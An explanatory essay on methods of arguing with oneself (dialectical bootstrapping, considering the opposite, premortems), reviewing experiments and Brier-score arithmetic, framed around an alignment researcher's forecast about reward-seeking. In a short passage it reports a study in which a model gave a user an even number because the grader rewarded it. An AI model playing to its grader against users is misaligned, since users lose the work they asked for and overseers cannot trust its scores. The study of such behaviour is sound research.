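# Arguing with oneself as a method for research judgment under deep uncertainty

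## What arguing with oneself means and how to judge whether it works

Arguing with oneself is a family of methods for improving a judgment by deliberately challenging it. After reaching a conclusion, a person assumes it is wrong and guesses again, lists reasons to doubt it, or writes out the best case for the other side, and then decides what to think. Psychologists have tested some of these methods in experiments. People who study long-term risks, including those from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), often recommend these methods to one another.

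The advice is most attractive to people who cannot check their answer. A researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, might face this problem in early 2026 when choosing a project for the coming year. One candidate is a method to stop models from tailoring their work to whatever scores it during training. The project is worth a year only if training really does push models to do this. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle this, so she has to choose without knowing.

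### Deep uncertainty

Her situation is an example of what the literature on decisions calls deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of plans that reach decades ahead, written for the American policy institute RAND, uses the term for situations in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes.

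A company that insures houses against fire faces ordinary risk. It does not know which house will burn, but it can estimate roughly how many will from decades of claims, and everyone agrees on what a loss is. An alignment researcher facing deep uncertainty has no accepted theory of what a long training run does to a model's aims, and no record of comparable runs from which to compute a frequency. Her colleagues may not even agree on how much the answer matters, because a model's slight tendency to tailor its answers to the scorer could be a nuisance that more training removes, or an early sign that the model behaves well only when it is being checked.

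Lempert and his co-authors wanted a computer to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, and people to look for a strategy that does reasonably well across most of them. They did not recommend introspection, partly because they had a low opinion of unaided human reasoning. They wrote that people excel at "neglecting inconvenient facts", whereas a computer can search for counterexamples to a cherished hypothesis without prejudice. RAND's short introduction to the field, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, lists overconfidence among the dangers of assuming that one knows the future. The basic reason to doubt that arguing with oneself can work is that the person who cherishes the hypothesis is also the one searching for counterexamples.

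### Five techniques

- In dialectical bootstrapping, which Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, proposed, a person assumes that a first estimate is wrong, makes a second on different grounds and averages the two.
- To consider the opposite is to look for reasons why one's judgment might be wrong.
- In a premortem, people imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why.
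- Steelmanning means stating the strongest case one can for a view one does not hold.
- A search for a crux looks for a belief such that changing one's mind about it would change one's conclusion.

These exercises produce different kinds of results. Averaging gives a new number but may not produce any written reasons. A premortem gives reasons but no number, and a crux gives a question to investigate.

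### A worked example

The researcher's problem is easier to handle as a claim that will prove either true or false:

> In tests of successive versions of a model from one reinforcement-learning run, later versions will side with their grader against their users more often than earlier ones.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated process called the grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. For a programming task, the grader may only run tests on the code and count how many pass. Developers save copies of the model during training, and these copies are the "successive versions" in the claim.

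Most of the time the grader rewards what the user wants, such as code that works. A model that tries to serve its users then behaves the same way as one that tries to satisfy its grader, so we can tell them apart only when the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number to satisfy the grader.

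The imagined researcher starts by giving the claim a 30% probability. Her one reason to believe it is that playing to the grader raises a model's score on almost any task, so lengthy training ought to strengthen the habit. She has two reasons to doubt it. Graders mostly reward what users want, so training seldom forces the model to choose between pleasing the grader and serving users. And a model can learn high-scoring habits without representing a grader at all. She has decided to take up the project if her probability reaches 50%.

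All these numbers are invented, but the question is real. It was open until July 2026 because nobody had measured the tendency directly. Earlier research had hinted at it by finding that one OpenAI model reasoned about graders more often as its training went on, but a model can reason about a grader and still do what the user asked. Højmark and colleagues published a direct measurement that July, which showed a rise that was clearer on some tests than on others.

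A single example can show how to use a technique, but it can't show that the technique is effective. Whoever makes up the numbers can make them move in the right direction with any technique, especially if they already know the answer.

### Estimate, confidence and reasons

Arguing with oneself can change the estimate, one's confidence in it, or the list of reasons. In the example, the estimate changes if the researcher moves from 30% to 40%. She has little confidence in the 30% if she thinks a week of reading could move her anywhere from 10% to 60%, and an exercise might narrow or widen that range without changing the estimate. The list of reasons changes if it grows from three to seven.

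Improving one of these does not always improve another. The researcher may find four new objections to her view, weigh them, and stay at 30%, which could be right if the objections are weak or cancel out. But she may also have written them down just for show, and a reader who sees only the finished page will struggle to tell which she did.

The practical consequences differ too. A move from 30% to 40% doesn't change her choice of project, since her threshold is 50%. A wider range might matter more, because if she realises that a few weeks of work could take her past 50%, a short trial is worth doing before she commits the year to anything. New objections can be useful to a colleague even when they don't change her own estimate.

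There is some evidence that the reasons people give for a forecast are only loosely related to its accuracy. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analysed 55,463 forecasts with written explanations from a tournament on world affairs that ran from 2011 to 2015. The length of an explanation had practically no correlation with the forecast's accuracy. Human raters still tended to rate longer explanations higher, with a correlation of 0.62 between length and average rating, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between ratings and accuracy was only 0.07.

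The explanations did contain useful information. The team had a language model score each one for sixty patterns of reasoning, and the combined score correlated with accuracy at 0.23 on the same set of forecasts. Signs of extreme confidence, oversimplification and one-sided use of evidence went with worse forecasts. The scores were better at identifying weak forecasts than the best ones. In a second dataset, however, human raters did about as well as the language model on single forecasts. But these are all correlations among people who wrote as they pleased. They don't show whether telling a one-sided forecaster to write a two-sided explanation would improve the forecast or just the explanation.

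### Scoring a probability

The researcher's 30% is a credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. A credence describes how strongly she believes the claim, so she can have one even where nobody agrees on the probabilities. At 30%, she should be as ready to bet on the claim as on drawing a red ball from a bag of three red balls and seven white ones.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone gives to claims match how often those claims prove true. A researcher who gives each of ten claims a 30% probability is well calibrated at that level if three prove true and poorly calibrated if seven do.

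Researchers mostly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Her 30% would score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the claim proved true and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it proved false. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives a useful baseline, which is that someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 every time. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the original score for weather forecasts. That version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly double the figures here on yes-or-no questions.

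Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say anything but what they believed. The squared gap meets that condition. Suppose a person believes a claim with probability *p* but states *f*. The score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on her choice of *f*, and the squared term before it is zero only when *f* equals *p*. If her belief is 30%, an honest answer has an expected score of 0.21. Saying 0% to sound decisive worsens the score to 0.30, and saying 50% to sound balanced worsens it to 0.25. Forecasters who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them were, in Brier's words, "fooling nobody but" themselves.

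A forecaster can be well calibrated and still score poorly. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. Another says 0% on five days, all of which stay dry, and 60% on the other five, three of which are wet. Her calibration is just as good, but her score is 0.12, which is lower and therefore better, because she can tell which days are more likely to be wet. An exercise that led people to abandon all their strong opinions might improve their calibration and still make their forecasts less useful.

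A single outcome is also very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the claim about graders proves true, 0.49 is a poor score, but three in ten of even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 30% claims will come true. Judging a technique requires many questions with known answers, and alignment research has few.

### Bias and noise

When a person repeats a judgment, bias is the error that stays the same and noise is the error that varies. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein suggest a quick way to experience both, which is to mark off five ten-second intervals on a stopwatch without looking at it. Suppose the results are 9.1, 9.4, 8.8, 9.3 and 8.9 seconds. The average is 9.1, so the bias is −0.9 seconds. The noise is the scatter around 9.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 seconds. The average squared error is the sum of their squares, 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86. Averaging the five attempts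 removes the scatter, but the answer is still 0.9 seconds short.

Professional judgments can be far noisier than this. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein report in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* that when software developers estimated the hours for the same task on two separate days, their two estimates differed by 71% on average.

The same authors compare noise to bullet holes seen from the back of a target, where anyone can see how widely the shots are spread without knowing where the bullseye is. If the alignment researcher asks herself the same question on three different days and answers 20%, 30% and 40%, she can see the spread without running an experiment, but she can't tell whether all three figures are far too low.

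This limits what anyone can learn about these techniques from open questions. On a question such as the one about graders, experimenters can check whether an exercise makes a person's answers steadier, but steadiness alone means little, since a person could achieve it by saying 50% every day. To find out whether an exercise brings answers closer to the truth, experimenters need questions whose answers they already have. Herzog and Hertwig asked participants for the dates of forty historical events, which the researchers could look up on Wikipedia.

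## Averaging two conflicting estimates from the same person

Herzog and Hertwig's participants dated all forty events without knowing that they would have to do it again. About half of them then received a four-step instruction for the second round:

1. Suppose that your first estimate is wrong.
2. Look for some reasons why. Which of your assumptions might be mistaken?
3. Decide what those reasons imply. Do they suggest a higher number or a lower one?
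4. Estimate again from this changed point of view.

The experimenters then averaged the two estimates. They named the method after Hegel's dialectic, in which a thesis and its antithesis combine in a synthesis, and after Baron Münchhausen, who in one version of his story pulls himself out of a swamp by his own bootstraps.

Averaging two estimates from the same person is meant to capture some of the benefit of averaging estimates from many people. At a livestock fair in 1906, about 800 visitors guessed the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton collected their guesses, and van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, recount that the average guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight 1,198. Some visitors guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled. Psychologists call several estimates of one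 quantity by the same person an inner crowd. An inner crowd is useful only if the estimates have different errors, which is harder to achieve when one person makes them all.

### When the average is closer to the truth

Suppose the true value is 100 and someone guesses 110 and then 120. The average, 115, is off by 15, which is no better than picking one of the two guesses at random would do on average. If the second guess is instead 80, it is still off by 20, but the average is 95, which is off by only 5. The errors partly cancel because the two guesses bracket the true value, meaning that they fall on opposite sides of it.

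However, most people would keep their first estimate rather than pick one at random, so Herzog and Hertwig worked out when the average is more accurate than the first estimate. If the true value is 100, a first estimate of 110 is off by 10, so the average must fall between 90 and 110 to be an improvement. This happens when the second estimate is between 70 and 110, which they call the gain range. A second estimate of 80 cuts the error from 10 to 5. A second estimate of 70 gives an average of 90, which is as far off as 110. A second estimate of 60 gives an average of 85, which is worse than the first estimate.

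If two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, the second can be almost three times as wrong as the first and their average will still be closer to the truth than the first was. If they fall on the same side, the second has to be more accurate than the first. The range of second estimates that help is always four times as wide as the first error, so it spans 40 units for a person who was off by 10 and only four for a person who was off by 1. A second estimate far from the first is therefore likely to help someone who is badly wrong but not someone who is nearly right.

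### The experiment with historical dates

The participants were 101 students at the University of Basel, and their first estimates typically missed by about 131 years. Fifty followed the four steps with their first estimates in view, and the other 51 simply estimated again. For each question, Herzog and Hertwig calculated the percentage by which averaging reduced the error of the first estimate, then took each person's median. They also calculated how averaging would have changed the error if the people who followed the four steps had averaged their first estimates with a stranger's instead.

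| First estimate averaged with | Reduction in error (percentage points) | Pairs that bracketed the true date |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's second guess, no instruction | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| The same person's second guess after the four steps | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another participant's first guess | 7.1 | 17.6% |

By this measure, contradicting oneself helped a little more than half as much as getting a second person's opinion. Averaging helped 36 of the 50 people who followed the four steps, made no difference to two and left 12 worse off. Their second estimates were not reliably more accurate than their first, so most of the gain came from combining the two.

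The groups also had different prize rules. The people following the four steps knew that only the better of their two estimates would count, which encouraged them to be bold. In the other group, a randomly chosen estimate counted. Herzog and Hertwig therefore had another 50 people estimate again under the first rule, without the four steps. They gained only 0.7 points, so the prize rule alone does not explain the difference.

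### The limit on repeating oneself

How much could a person gain by guessing again and again? Van Dolder and van den Assem answer this with a model that splits the error of any guess into three parts:

error = shared bias + personal bias + noise.

Shared bias is the error that everyone makes, perhaps because a jar's shape makes it look fuller than it is. Personal bias is one person's lasting tendency to guess higher or lower than others do. Noise is the part of the error that changes from one of that person's guesses to the next. In the model, personal bias and noise are independent and average to zero across people and guesses.

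Let *m* be the shared bias, *P* the variance of personal bias across people and *N* the variance of the noise. If one person averages *k* guesses, the expected squared error is

*m*² + *P* + *N*/*k*.

Only the noise shrinks, because the person's own bias is in every guess. If *T* different people make one guess each, the expected squared error of their average is

*m*² + (*P* + *N*)/*T*.

Here personal bias shrinks as well. Now let the single person guess endlessly, so that *N*/*k* falls to zero and *m*² + *P* remains. To find the number of people who would do equally well, set (*P* + *N*)/*T* equal to *P*. The answer is

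*T* = 1 + *N*/*P*.

For example, let *m*² be 1, *P* be 2 and *N* be 1. A single guess has an expected squared error of 4. Averaging more and more guesses from the same person lowers the error toward 3, while averaging one guess each from two people lowers it to 2.5. Averaging guesses from more and more people lowers it toward 1, the part of the error they all share.

Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated the limit using guesses from Holland Casino, a Dutch state-owned chain. At the end of 2013, 2014 and 2015, the casinos displayed a champagne-glass-shaped container full of small objects and offered €100,000 for the closest guess at how many it held. Visitors made about 1.2 million guesses, and each year about 60,000 people guessed more than once. The analysis used logarithms, so guessing double the true number counted as just as wrong as guessing half of it.

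Averaging endless guesses from one person was about as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.5 people. Adding one guess from another person therefore helped more than adding any number of one's own. The estimates ranged from 1.46 to 1.57 people, after shuffling the order of each person's guesses to remove the effect of learning. They imply that personal bias varied about twice as much as noise did.

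The casino data also show how large a shared bias can be. In 2015 the container held 22,186 casino chips, and the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 41,278. Another 400,000 guesses would not have corrected this error. AI researchers who learned from the same few papers might also share a bias.

The figure of 1.5 applies to plain repetition, in which a person's bias stays the same. The four steps are meant to change that bias by making the person think of new reasons. The second estimate may then have a different personal bias, and averaging can remove some of it. If the biases in the two estimates have equal variance and a correlation of *r*, averaging changes the variance from *P* to *P*(1 + *r*)/2, which is a quarter smaller when *r* is 0.5 and no smaller when *r* is 1. So 1.5 people is not an upper limit for dialectical bootstrapping. But the new reasons can also be bad ones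 that add to a person's bias, or popular ones that push everybody's estimates in the same direction.

### Waiting before the second guess

Another way to get a different second guess is to wait until the person has partly forgotten the first. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tried this in a 2008 study that started much of this research. They asked eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. Some people had to guess again at once and others three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the study in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), after publicly registering their methods and planned analyses. In their study, 471 students guessed again at once and 140 waited. The table gives the mean squared error in both studies, and lower is better.

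| Study and timing of second guess | First guess | Second guess | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler, at once | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler, after three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues, at once | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues, after three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In all four groups, the average was more accurate than either guess. Second guesses were worse than first ones, so people probably had not looked up the answers in between. The basic effect is real but small. The square roots of 589 and 541 give typical errors of about 24 and 23 percentage points.

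The value of waiting is less certain. In the original study, averaging reduced the squared error of the first guess by 47 points when people guessed again at once and by 95 when they waited. In the replication, the reductions were 48 and 50. Waiting did increase the average's gain over the second guess in the replication, but the team had not planned that comparison, and waiting made no significant difference to that gain in the original data.

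The casino guesses also support waiting. When players entered two guesses at the same time, the squared error of the average was 16–18% lower than the average squared error of the two guesses. When more than five weeks separated the guesses, it was about 30% lower. The correlation between the guesses fell from above 0.8 to about 0.5, and the share of pairs that bracketed the truth rose from about 15% to over 25%. But the players chose when to guess again, and they could have discussed the container with friends in the meantime. Even assuming endlessly long waits between guesses, van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that averaging one person's guesses is at best as accurate as averaging single guesses from 1.75 to 1.99 people.

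### The dispute over the historical dates

In *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis reanalysed the historical-date data and disputed the conclusion the table of gains seems to support, that the four steps worked and merely guessing again did almost nothing. People who merely guessed again gave exactly the same date 20.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% for people who followed the four steps. Averaging two identical guesses produces no gain.

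Those zeros have a large effect on a median. If a person's gains on five questions are −4, 0, 0, 6 and 20, the average gain is 4.4 but the median is 0. In the group that merely guessed again, 29 of the 51 people had a median gain of zero.

White and Antonakis instead compared each person's median error before and after averaging. The typical error fell from 130.9 years to 125.8 with the four steps and from 130.5 to 125.4 without them, an improvement of 5.1 years in both groups. The extra group that had guessed again under the bolder prize rule also improved by 5.1 years. Of the five accuracy measures they tried, the three that took a median of gains favoured the four steps, and the two that compared median errors showed no significant advantage.

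Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, conceded that the advantage depends on the measure but defended their own. They argued that people's reluctance to change their answers is a psychological fact that the four steps are meant to overcome, so there is no reason to remove its effect from the results. They added that the four steps are only one way of getting a person to make a conflicting estimate.

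Both measures are legitimate. One measures how much averaging helps on a typical question, and the other measures how much a person's typical error shrinks. But a benefit that appears on only one of them, in an experiment with about fifty people per group, is weak evidence for the instruction. Both sides found that averaging helped, so their disagreement doesn't weaken the case for averaging itself.

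Later experiments have not settled the matter. Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023), in *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd*, compared the four steps with plain repetition and with a simpler instruction to estimate what people in general would answer. They measured the reduction in mean squared error, which avoids the problem with medians. Among 452 Japanese adults, the 95% confidence interval for the gain was about 20 to 69 with the four steps and −1 to 34 with plain repetition. A laboratory experiment with 90 students found the opposite order, with intervals of −6 to 51 for the four steps and 20 to 64 for plain repetition. In the laboratory, estimating what people in general would answer did better than both, at 58 to 136.

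In the laboratory experiment, Fujisaki and colleagues also showed the students both of their estimates and asked for a final answer, without telling them to average. All three groups were more confident in their final answer than in their first. But among the students who had followed the four steps, the final answers were no more accurate than the first ones. Someone who uses the method alone and then picks whichever number feels right may therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate.

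Nearly all of these questions had answers that someone could look up. In *It's Tough to Make Predictions, Especially About the Future*, Illingworth, Dougherty and colleagues (2020) also asked about future events, such as how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and where the Dow Jones index would stand by a given date. In an experiment with 299 people, dialectical bootstrapping improved the averaged estimates more than the other exercises did. In another with 2,458 people, the most effective exercise was having them type in similar numbers to make them forget their earlier answers. The team described all these effects as small. In a review, Herzog and Hertwig (2014) called the evidence for averaging "somewhat mixed" on questions with no obvious limits on a reasonable answer.

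### Taking the view of someone who disagrees

People asked for a second estimate tend to stay close to their first. In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022) tried to overcome this by asking people to imagine a friend who often disagrees with them and to answer as that friend would. In five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults, they reported that averaging this answer with the person's own was more accurate than averaging two ordinary guesses. Imagining a friend who usually agrees did not help. Herzog and Hertwig had earlier found gains from a similar exercise, in which people forecast the 2007 Swiss election from their own point of view and from that of someone unlike them.

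Fiechter (2024), in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, reanalysed the 2022 data and concluded that the benefit was an illusion. An instruction may help on some questions and do harm on others, and the experiments used few questions. Thousands of people answering the same ten questions can show precisely what the instruction does on those ten, but little about what it would do on others. The original analysis did not allow for these differences between questions, and the overall benefit disappeared when Fiechter did.

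Van de Calseyde and Efendić addressed the objection in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (2025). They wrote 120 questions for their first two experiments and gave each participant ten of them, then used 30 questions in a third. The three experiments had 2,884 participants in total. Imagining the friend did make people's two guesses differ more. In the first experiment, the guesses bracketed the truth 36% of the time with the friend and 21% without, and the correlation between them dropped from 0.74 to 0.33. Across all questions, though, the instruction gave a statistically clear benefit in only one of the three experiments, and only barely.

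Imagining the friend beat a plain second guess more often on hard questions, meaning those where people's first guesses were far from the truth. On the hardest questions, it did better on 20 of 30 in the first experiment, 22 of 30 in the second and 13 of 15 in the third. On the easiest, it did better on only 11 of 30, 9 of 30 and 5 of 15.

The gain range explains why, since a big jump in the right direction still lands inside the range when the first guess is far off, but almost any big jump lands outside it when the first guess is close. Some of the pattern in the first two experiments may be circular, because the authors ranked the questions by the same first guesses they used to calculate the gains. A run of unlucky first guesses would make a question look hard and also leave more room for improvement. In the third experiment, the authors used the earlier data to fix the ranking in advance,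 and the pattern held.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the method, since nobody can measure how wrong a first guess is without knowing the answer. The same pattern appeared when a question counted as hard if people's first guesses varied widely, which can be observed before the answer is known. Many questions in AI alignment are hard by that standard. But a researcher has to collect other people's estimates to see how widely they vary, and she can then average those instead of imagining a friend's estimate.

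Averaging two guesses is especially risky when the answer is near the end of a scale. Van de Calseyde and Efendić describe an example in Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*. When they asked what percentage of American adults own a cell phone, imagining a friend who disagreed made the averages worse. The true answer was 95%. Suppose someone first guesses 90%. A second guess helps only if it is higher, and only ten points of the scale remain above 90%, so a friend who disagrees has far more room to answer lower. If the friend's answer is 60%, the average is 75% and the error grows from 5 points to 20.

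### A person's accuracy and a crowd's

Researchers also study whether an instruction makes a whole crowd's average more accurate, which can happen even when averaging one person's estimates doesn't improve on that person's first. Suppose the true value is 100 and everyone in a crowd guesses 120. If an experimenter got half of them to guess 60 instead, the crowd's average would be 90, which is off by 10 instead of 20, but the average individual error would rise from 20 to 30. *Promoting Erroneous Divergent Opinions Increases the Wisdom of Crowds* (2024) proposes a strategy of this kind, in which people start from misleading numbers so that their errors vary more.

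The most recent evidence on dialectical bootstrapping comes from *From inner diversity to outer crowds* (2026), which uses data from several earlier studies to compare the average of a crowd's first estimates with the average of its second estimates. After the dialectical instruction, the second average was less accurate than the first, which the paper attributes to increased bias. Simply guessing again made almost no difference to the crowd's accuracy. Imagining a friend who disagreed changed the crowd's answers to individual questions but did not improve them overall. Imagining what people in general would say helped on a set of 20 questions but not on a set of eight.

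This result is consistent with the finding that individuals gain from averaging their own guesses. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 90 and 110, so their average is exactly right. They then argue with themselves and guess again. The one who guessed 90 now guesses 115, and the one who guessed 110 now guesses 95. Their second guesses average 105, so the crowd's estimate is worse. But each person's own two guesses average 102.5, which reduces each person's error from 10 to 2.5.

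The reanalysis still counts against the idea that looking for reasons improves people's estimates. It suggests that the reasons people find can push many of their estimates in the same wrong direction. If every member of a research group does the exercise before a meeting, the group may do better to average the estimates members made before the exercise.

### From quantities to probabilities

The alignment researcher in the worked example, who gave her claim about graders a 30% probability, now follows the four steps. She supposes that 30% is wrong and decides that her weakest assumption is that training rarely forces a model to choose between its grader and its users. Graders for programming tasks contain mistakes, and a model that makes millions of attempts might run into them often, which suggests that 30% was too low. Her second estimate is 60%, and the average of the two is 45%.

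Her Brier scores would be as follows.

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Second estimate, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Average of those two scores | 0.325 | 0.225 |
| Score of the averaged estimate, 45% | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |

The averaged estimate scores better than the two estimates do on average, whichever way the claim turns out. This is only part of the benefit that people got with dates and percentages, because the average of two probabilities can never score better than the better of the two. A yes-or-no outcome is either 1 or 0, and every probability lies between them, so two probabilities can never bracket the outcome. If the claim is true, both of her estimates were too low, and if it is false, both were too high. Of these three estimates, 60% scores best if the claim is true, and 30% scores best if it is false.

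The gain of 0.0225 comes entirely from squaring. For two probabilities *a* and *b* and an outcome *o*,

((*a* + *b*)/2 − *o*)² = ½(*a* − *o*)² + ½(*b* − *o*)² − ((*a* − *b*)/2)².

The last term is the gain, and it depends only on how far apart the estimates are. Hers are 0.30 apart, so the gain is the square of half that distance, 0.15² = 0.0225. Even someone with no idea of the answer can get this gain. If they say 0% and then 100%, their two estimates have an average score of 0.5, while the average estimate of 50% scores 0.25, an improvement of 0.25.

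It is more useful to compare averaging with keeping the 30%. Moving to 45% improves her score by 0.1875 if the claim is true and worsens it by 0.1125 if it is false. The expected gain and loss balance if the claim has a 37.5% chance of being true, halfway between 30% and 45%. Over many similar claims, averaging would improve her average score if more than 37.5% of them turned out to be true.

In this long-run sense, her two estimates can bracket how often similar claims prove true. Her first estimate was 30% and her second was 60%. If the frequency is 40%, averaging helps when the second estimate is between 30% and 70%, as hers is. If the frequency is 35%, that range shrinks to between 30% and 50%, and averaging makes her estimate worse. Unlike a weather forecaster, she cannot look up the frequency, and she might not even agree with her colleagues about which claims are similar, so she has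 no way to tell whether averaging improved her estimate.

The new number also depends heavily on how far she moved her second estimate from her first. At 45%, she is still below her threshold of 50%. If she had made her second estimate 75% for the same reasons, the average would have been 52.5% and she would have committed a year to the project. The four steps help her work out which direction to move, but not how far. With an average this close to her threshold, she would do better to find out how often graders for programming tasks contain mistakes than to rely on the average.

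Averaging can do the most damage to probabilities near 0% or 100%. Suppose she gives another claim 2%, and claims like it do come true 2% of the time. Her expected Brier score is 0.0196. If she then assumes that she is wrong, thinks of some reasons and says 50%, the average is 26% and her expected score rises to 0.0772, almost four times as high. By comparison, when an estimate of 30% is right, averaging it with 60% raises the expected score only from 0.21 to 0.2325. An estimate of 2% can hardly go lower, so almost any serious attempt to disagree with herself will raise it.

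## Looking for reasons one is wrong

People can also use objections without averaging estimates. In the technique called "consider the opposite", a person forms a judgment, looks for reasons it might be wrong, and only then decides what to believe. Herzog and Hertwig borrowed this instruction for their four steps, and they also gave some students a version that produces a single number. These students made an estimate without entering it, thought of a few reasons it could be wrong, and then entered their best estimate.

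### Considering the opposite and trying to be fair

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared asking people to consider the opposite with asking them to be fair, in two experiments. In the first, people evaluated new evidence about a social issue. People who already hold a view on such an issue tend to accept studies that support it and find fault with studies that don't. In the second, people tested an impression of someone's personality. A person who suspects that a stranger is outgoing might ask what she enjoys about parties, a question whose answer will make almost anyone sound outgoing.

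Some participants were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Others were told to consider the opposite, or were given materials that made the opposite possibility hard to overlook. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

A likely reason is that people who already think they are being fair don't know what to do differently when asked to be fair. Considering the opposite gives them a specific task. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes one such prompt, in which people ask themselves whether they would have thought as highly of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion.

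Trying harder doesn't seem to be enough either. According to Axt and To, the evidence that financial incentives reduce bias is weak. In *Reducing the causal illusion* (2025), for example, experimenters offered people money for judging correctly whether a treatment caused patients to recover. The payments did not reduce people's tendency to see an effect that wasn't there.

### Contrary reasons and overconfidence

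In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested whether people are overconfident because they neglect evidence against the answer they prefer. They asked general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right.

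In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For another ten questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated how strong each reason was.

| | Ordinary instructions | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 9.1 | 2.8 |
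| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

Under ordinary instructions, people scored hardly better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Listing reasons improved the score by 0.037, and a little under half of that came from better calibration. The rest came from getting more answers right and from better separating likely answers from unlikely ones, although neither change was statistically significant by itself.

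A second experiment, with 200 people, tested which part of the exercise was useful. Everyone answered thirty questions in the ordinary way. For thirty more, they chose an answer and wrote down one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each before stating a probability. In the table, calibration error is the average squared gap between the probabilities people stated and how often they were right.

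| Reasons requested | Overconfidence, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 → 9.4 points | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One against it | 7.4 → 5.2 points | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 → 5.7 points | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Koriat and colleagues concluded that only contrary reasons help, because the improvement in calibration was statistically significant only in the group that wrote contrary reasons and no supporting ones. But calibration error also fell by 0.006 in the group that wrote one reason of each kind, so the experiment is weak evidence that adding a supporting reason removes the benefit. The reduction in overconfidence was not significant in any of the three groups.

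The more informative result is that writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing. People probably think of such reasons anyway, and if the effort of writing had been what helped, the people who wrote them should have improved too.

Contrary reasons were also hard to produce. Eleven of the 66 people who had to write them wrote mostly supporting reasons, and the researchers excluded these 11 people from the main analysis. When people wrote one supporting reason and one contrary reason, the contrary reason often just qualified the supporting one. For example, someone who thinks the Sabines were Roman because the name sounds Latin might add that she isn't sure it is Latin, but that gives no reason to think they were Indian.

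Even people who wrote down good objections may not have used them. In the first experiment, the probability people stated correlated at 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for the chosen answer, and at zero with the strength of their first reason for the rejected one. Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to list objections made people less confident in general, but that they still relied on supporting reasons to decide which answers deserved more confidence.

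A general loss of confidence helps people who are overconfident, as these participants were. Subtracting nine points from every probability would have removed their average overconfidence without anyone thinking of a reason they might be wrong. But the same loss would harm someone who was well calibrated. Two of the explanations Axt and To give for the technique raise this worry. People may split the difference between two possibilities, or feel less certain and move toward the middle of the scale.

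*Known Unknowns* (2015) proposes that people list what they don't know about a question before they state their confidence. This reduced overconfidence more than considering the alternative did, and it lowered confidence mainly on topics where people had been overconfident.

### Later tests

Axt and To call considering the opposite "a widely successful debiasing strategy". One line of research concerns anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against such a number gave estimates further from it.

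The effects are not always large or consistent. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, a 2024 experiment, people rated a supplier after seeing a high score for its past performance. Considering the opposite lowered their average rating on cost from 6.21 to 5.75 and their stated chance of using the supplier again from 74% to 68%, but did not clearly change their rating of its service. The two reductions are statistically significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the technique could not have raised the ratings.

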